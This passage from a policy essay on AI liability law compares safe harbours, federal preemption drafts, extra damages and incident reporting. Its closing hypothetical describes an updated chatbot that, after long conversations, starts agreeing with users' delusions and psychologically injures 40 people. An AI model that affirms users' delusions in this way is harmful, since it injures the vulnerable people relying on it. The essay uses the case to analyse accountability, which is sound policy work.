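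The shield also matters most when the certifier has made a mistake. If certificates were always accurate, certified developers would have taken proper care and would win most negligence suits anyway. The shield would save them legal costs and worry, and victims would lose little. But if a certifier approved a developer with weak safeguards, the shield would defeat claims that should have succeeded. Victims could still sue the criminal who misused the model, but criminals can rarely pay for the damage from a large cyberattack.

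Victims might want to sue the certifier instead. The June draft would bar such suits over catastrophes unless victims could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". The draft doesn't shield developers, so victims could still sue them. But if a legislature combined the draft's immunity for certifiers with Ball's protection for developers, victims could have nobody to sue. The legislature could avoid this by requiring certifiers to carry insurance and by withdrawing protection from any developer that had misled its certifier.

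### A federal minimum with lawsuits above it

Under a regulatory minimum, a developer must do certain things before release, and injured people can still argue that it should have done more. American drug law mostly works this way. The preemption clauses in federal bills will largely determine whether AI law does too.

Congress came close to displacing much more in 2025, when a budget bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "regulating" AI. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper opposing the ban, argued that it would block lawsuits over deaths and injuries, because the Supreme Court has treated such suits as a form of regulation. The ban preserved general laws only if they treated AI like other systems with comparable functions. The paper objected that AI usually replaces a person, so there may be no comparable system. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove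 the ban.

Later drafts are narrower and do more to preserve lawsuits.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What it would preserve | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws that make AI easier to deploy, and some general laws | 10 years |
| Ball's 2025 draft | New duties on how developers train, test or release models, in four areas including mental health | General laws, and rules for those who deploy or use AI | 3 years |
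| Great American AI Act draft | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of models | General laws, common-law remedies and rules on deployment | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting | General laws, rules on use and deployment, and laws protecting minors | No end date |

The Great American AI Act draft is the clearest about injury suits. It states that its preemption clause does not limit or change any remedy under a state's common law, the law that judges make. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that this includes product liability claims. This limit on preemption is important because the draft's definition of development includes evaluating a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Without the limit, a developer could argue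 that a suit over inadequate testing was an attempt to regulate development.

A state statute that changed the rules of those suits would be less secure. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, would instruct courts to examine how developers test frontier models. A developer could argue that the bill specifically regulates development and is not a common-law remedy. The state would answer that it only clarifies existing product liability law. The state would have a stronger case under the FRONTIER Act, which would displace a shorter list of duties that doesn't include liability.

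Bullock's main objection to the June draft is that it would displace too many other laws. Besides the frontier safety laws that the draft would turn into federal ones, Trahan's office listed only a few, including California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as how its drafters described it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about deploying chatbots could be displaced if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks some state laws on children's use of chatbots might be at risk.

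The draft would also have blocked future state laws. Bullock considers this the greater drawback, because states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and more dangerous models may need stricter rules by 2029. Bullock proposes that federal law displace state rules only on the subjects it regulates itself.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced later in July, is close to that. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says its preemption clause matches the functions the bill takes over. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects that the clause never expires. In the June draft, both the preemption and the main federal duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. A permanent clause gives companies more certainty, but states couldn't respond if Congress let the federal rules go out of date.

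Ordinary negligence and product liability are generally applicable laws, so suits over testing should survive the FRONTIER Act. But its sponsors' summary doesn't list common-law remedies separately, and the Honda airbag case showed that a suit can fail even under a statute that preserves liability. If the final text repeated the June draft's sentence on common-law remedies, developers would have less room to argue that the Act bars these suits.

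Supporters of federal rules say that companies need one national standard, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists this aim among the sponsors' reasons for the draft. This is a good argument for national rules on reports and audits, which would otherwise differ between states for no useful reason. The argument is weaker for lawsuits, and juries in different states could still disagree under any of the 2026 drafts.

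Bullock gives a better reason for a federal minimum: states can't enforce a demanding one. xAI can satisfy California's law with a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for such frameworks and raised the authorised budget of its AI centre from about $15 million a year to $100 million.

Without a statute, federal officials may also improvise. On 12 June 2026, the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials used powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process, but he doesn't decide whether the danger justified the order.

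### Extra damages for developers that did not look

If lawsuits could hold developers to more than a federal minimum, some developers would still have a reason to avoid learning about problems with their products. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures add a penalty to successful suits. A developer that had injured someone would pay more than the victim's loss if it had not hired competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically. It could also pay more if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident. The extra money could go to the government or to the victim, and giving it to victims would encourage more people to sue.

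For the developer that refused the $500,000 test, extra damages of 125% of the compensation would make skipping the test cost as much as running it. If the extra damages were any higher, the developer would choose to test.

If victims without test results win only 2% of the time, perhaps because the illness has many possible causes, skipping the test would cost the developer $100,000, while testing would cost about $1.9 million. To make skipping the test as expensive as testing, the extra damages would have to be about 18 times the compensation. Because developers pay extra damages only when a victim wins, the penalty is weakest when the lack of test results makes winning hardest.

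Legislators would also have to define what makes an evaluator independent. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of AI companies founded many of the leading evaluation organisations and still make up much of their staff. Some probably still own shares in AI companies. A developer could avoid the penalty by hiring a friendly evaluator. A state could reduce this risk by accepting only evaluators licensed by a regulator, with rules on funding and conflicts of interest like those in the June draft. The regulator would then decide who could investigate, and the court would penalise developers that hadn't let them do so.

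Ramakrishnan doesn't expect such penalties to replace regulation of the largest risks. They seem more useful for ordinary harms, where victims win in court often enough for developers to fear the penalties.

### Passing information both ways

Incident reports could help injured people, who often don't know that others have been injured in the same way. But if every report became evidence against the developer that wrote it, developers would report as little as the law allowed.

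Under the June draft, officials would send Congress and the president an anonymised annual summary of incidents, and verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom of information law. But developers and verifiers would have to keep the full reports for five years, and the exemption doesn't prevent a court from ordering a company to produce its copy. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports. An attorney general who suspected a company of deceiving the public about safety could then compare its advertising with its verifier's findings.

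Legislators could protect an AI developer's analysis of an incident from use in lawsuits, while keeping the developer's logs, test results and saved models available to plaintiffs. A 2005 federal law has a similar rule for American hospitals. What they report to patient safety organisations is generally privileged, but patients can still obtain their medical records and use them in court. With such a rule for AI, engineers could write candidly about what went wrong, and the company couldn't hide a test result by attaching it to a report.

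Regulators also need information from lawsuits. The European Union will maintain a public database of final judgments by appeal courts and the highest courts in cases under its new directive. The database will help, but it will miss most disputes because they settle without a judgment.

In the 1990s, lawyers brought and settled suits over failing Firestone tyres for years before federal regulators noticed the pattern. Congress responded in 2000 with a law requiring carmakers to report death and injury claims regularly to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. A similar law could require AI developers to tell a regulator about every claim of serious injury, even if they dispute it or settle it confidentially. Many claims would be mistaken, but a regulator that received thirty similar ones in a month would know what to investigate.

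### One harmful update under each design

Suppose in March 2028 a developer updates its chatbot to make it friendlier. The developer has run every test the law requires, but none involved long conversations. After a hundred or so messages, the updated model starts to agree with users' delusions. Within six weeks, 40 adults suffer medically recognised psychological injuries worth $500,000 each, or $20 million in total. Researchers had already published a test for this behaviour that would have cost $1 million to run. Experts later run it on the saved version of the model and find the problem immediately.

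| Design | Who pays | What people learn | Do the required tests change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European directive | Probably the developer, without proof of carelessness | Claimants see relevant evidence, and the public sees final appeal judgments | Only if officials revise their guidance |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Probably the developer | Plaintiffs can use six years of records | No, but rivals would probably add this one |
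| Safe harbour | The developer, unless the shield covers the claims | The certifier learns that its standard had a gap | Quickly, if the certifier acts |
| FRONTIER Act with lawsuits above it | The developer, if users win under state law | Lawsuits bring out the evidence, but the developer may not have to report the incident | Probably not |
| Extra damages | The developer, possibly more than $20 million | Much the same as in an ordinary lawsuit | No, but skipping such tests costs more |

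In Europe, the users couldn't rely on the presumption that applies when a developer breaks safety rules, because this developer broke none. They would have to argue that people are entitled to expect a chatbot not to encourage delusions. The developer couldn't blame the timing of the update, which it controlled. Nor could it claim that nobody could have discovered the problem, since a published test existed. It could still dispute whether the chatbot caused each person's illness.

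The Future of Life Institute's bill would help American users prove the defect. Its retesting factor covers an update made by fine-tuning, so a failure to retest would count against the developer. The users would still have to prove that the defect caused their harm.

Under Ball's safe harbour, the result depends on what counts as misuse. These users were only talking to the chatbot, so the protection shouldn't apply. But OpenAI has described Adam Raine's conversations as misuse, partly because its terms prohibited users from seeking advice about self-harm. If certified developers could define misuse in their own terms of service, they could widen their protection by prohibiting more. The statute would therefore need its own definition, such as deliberately using a model to harm someone else. Under the broader defence in the early version of SB 813, the users might have to bear the loss.

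The two federal drafts differ over reporting. The June draft counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, and that might include safeguards that stop working in long conversations. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower definition that mainly covers catastrophic harm, stolen weights and loss of control, so this developer would probably have nothing to report. The Act's minimum requirements also concern catastrophic risk, and officials would have little authority to add a test for delusions. A state could still act through its rules on deploying chatbots, but Ball's draft statute would bar states for three years from imposing a new duty on developers to test for harm to mental health. Injured people could still sue.

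If all 40 users won, extra damages at 125% of compensation would add $25 million, and the developer would owe $45 million in total. Hiring independent evaluators to test for cyberattack risks wouldn't spare the developer, because those evaluators hadn't investigated this kind of harm.

In each case a lawsuit could expose the missing test, but no regulator would have to respond. A legislature could require a response. For example, once a court had found a developer liable, or a regulator had received a set number of similar injury claims, the regulator might have 90 days to add a test or publish its reasons for refusing. Officials might keep adding tests for the last accident until developers had little time to look for new problems. Allowing the regulator to refuse, and requiring it to remove tests that no longer find anything, would reduce that danger. In this example, the 40 claims could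 lead to a long-conversation test for every developer by autumn 2028, probably years before the first case reached a jury.
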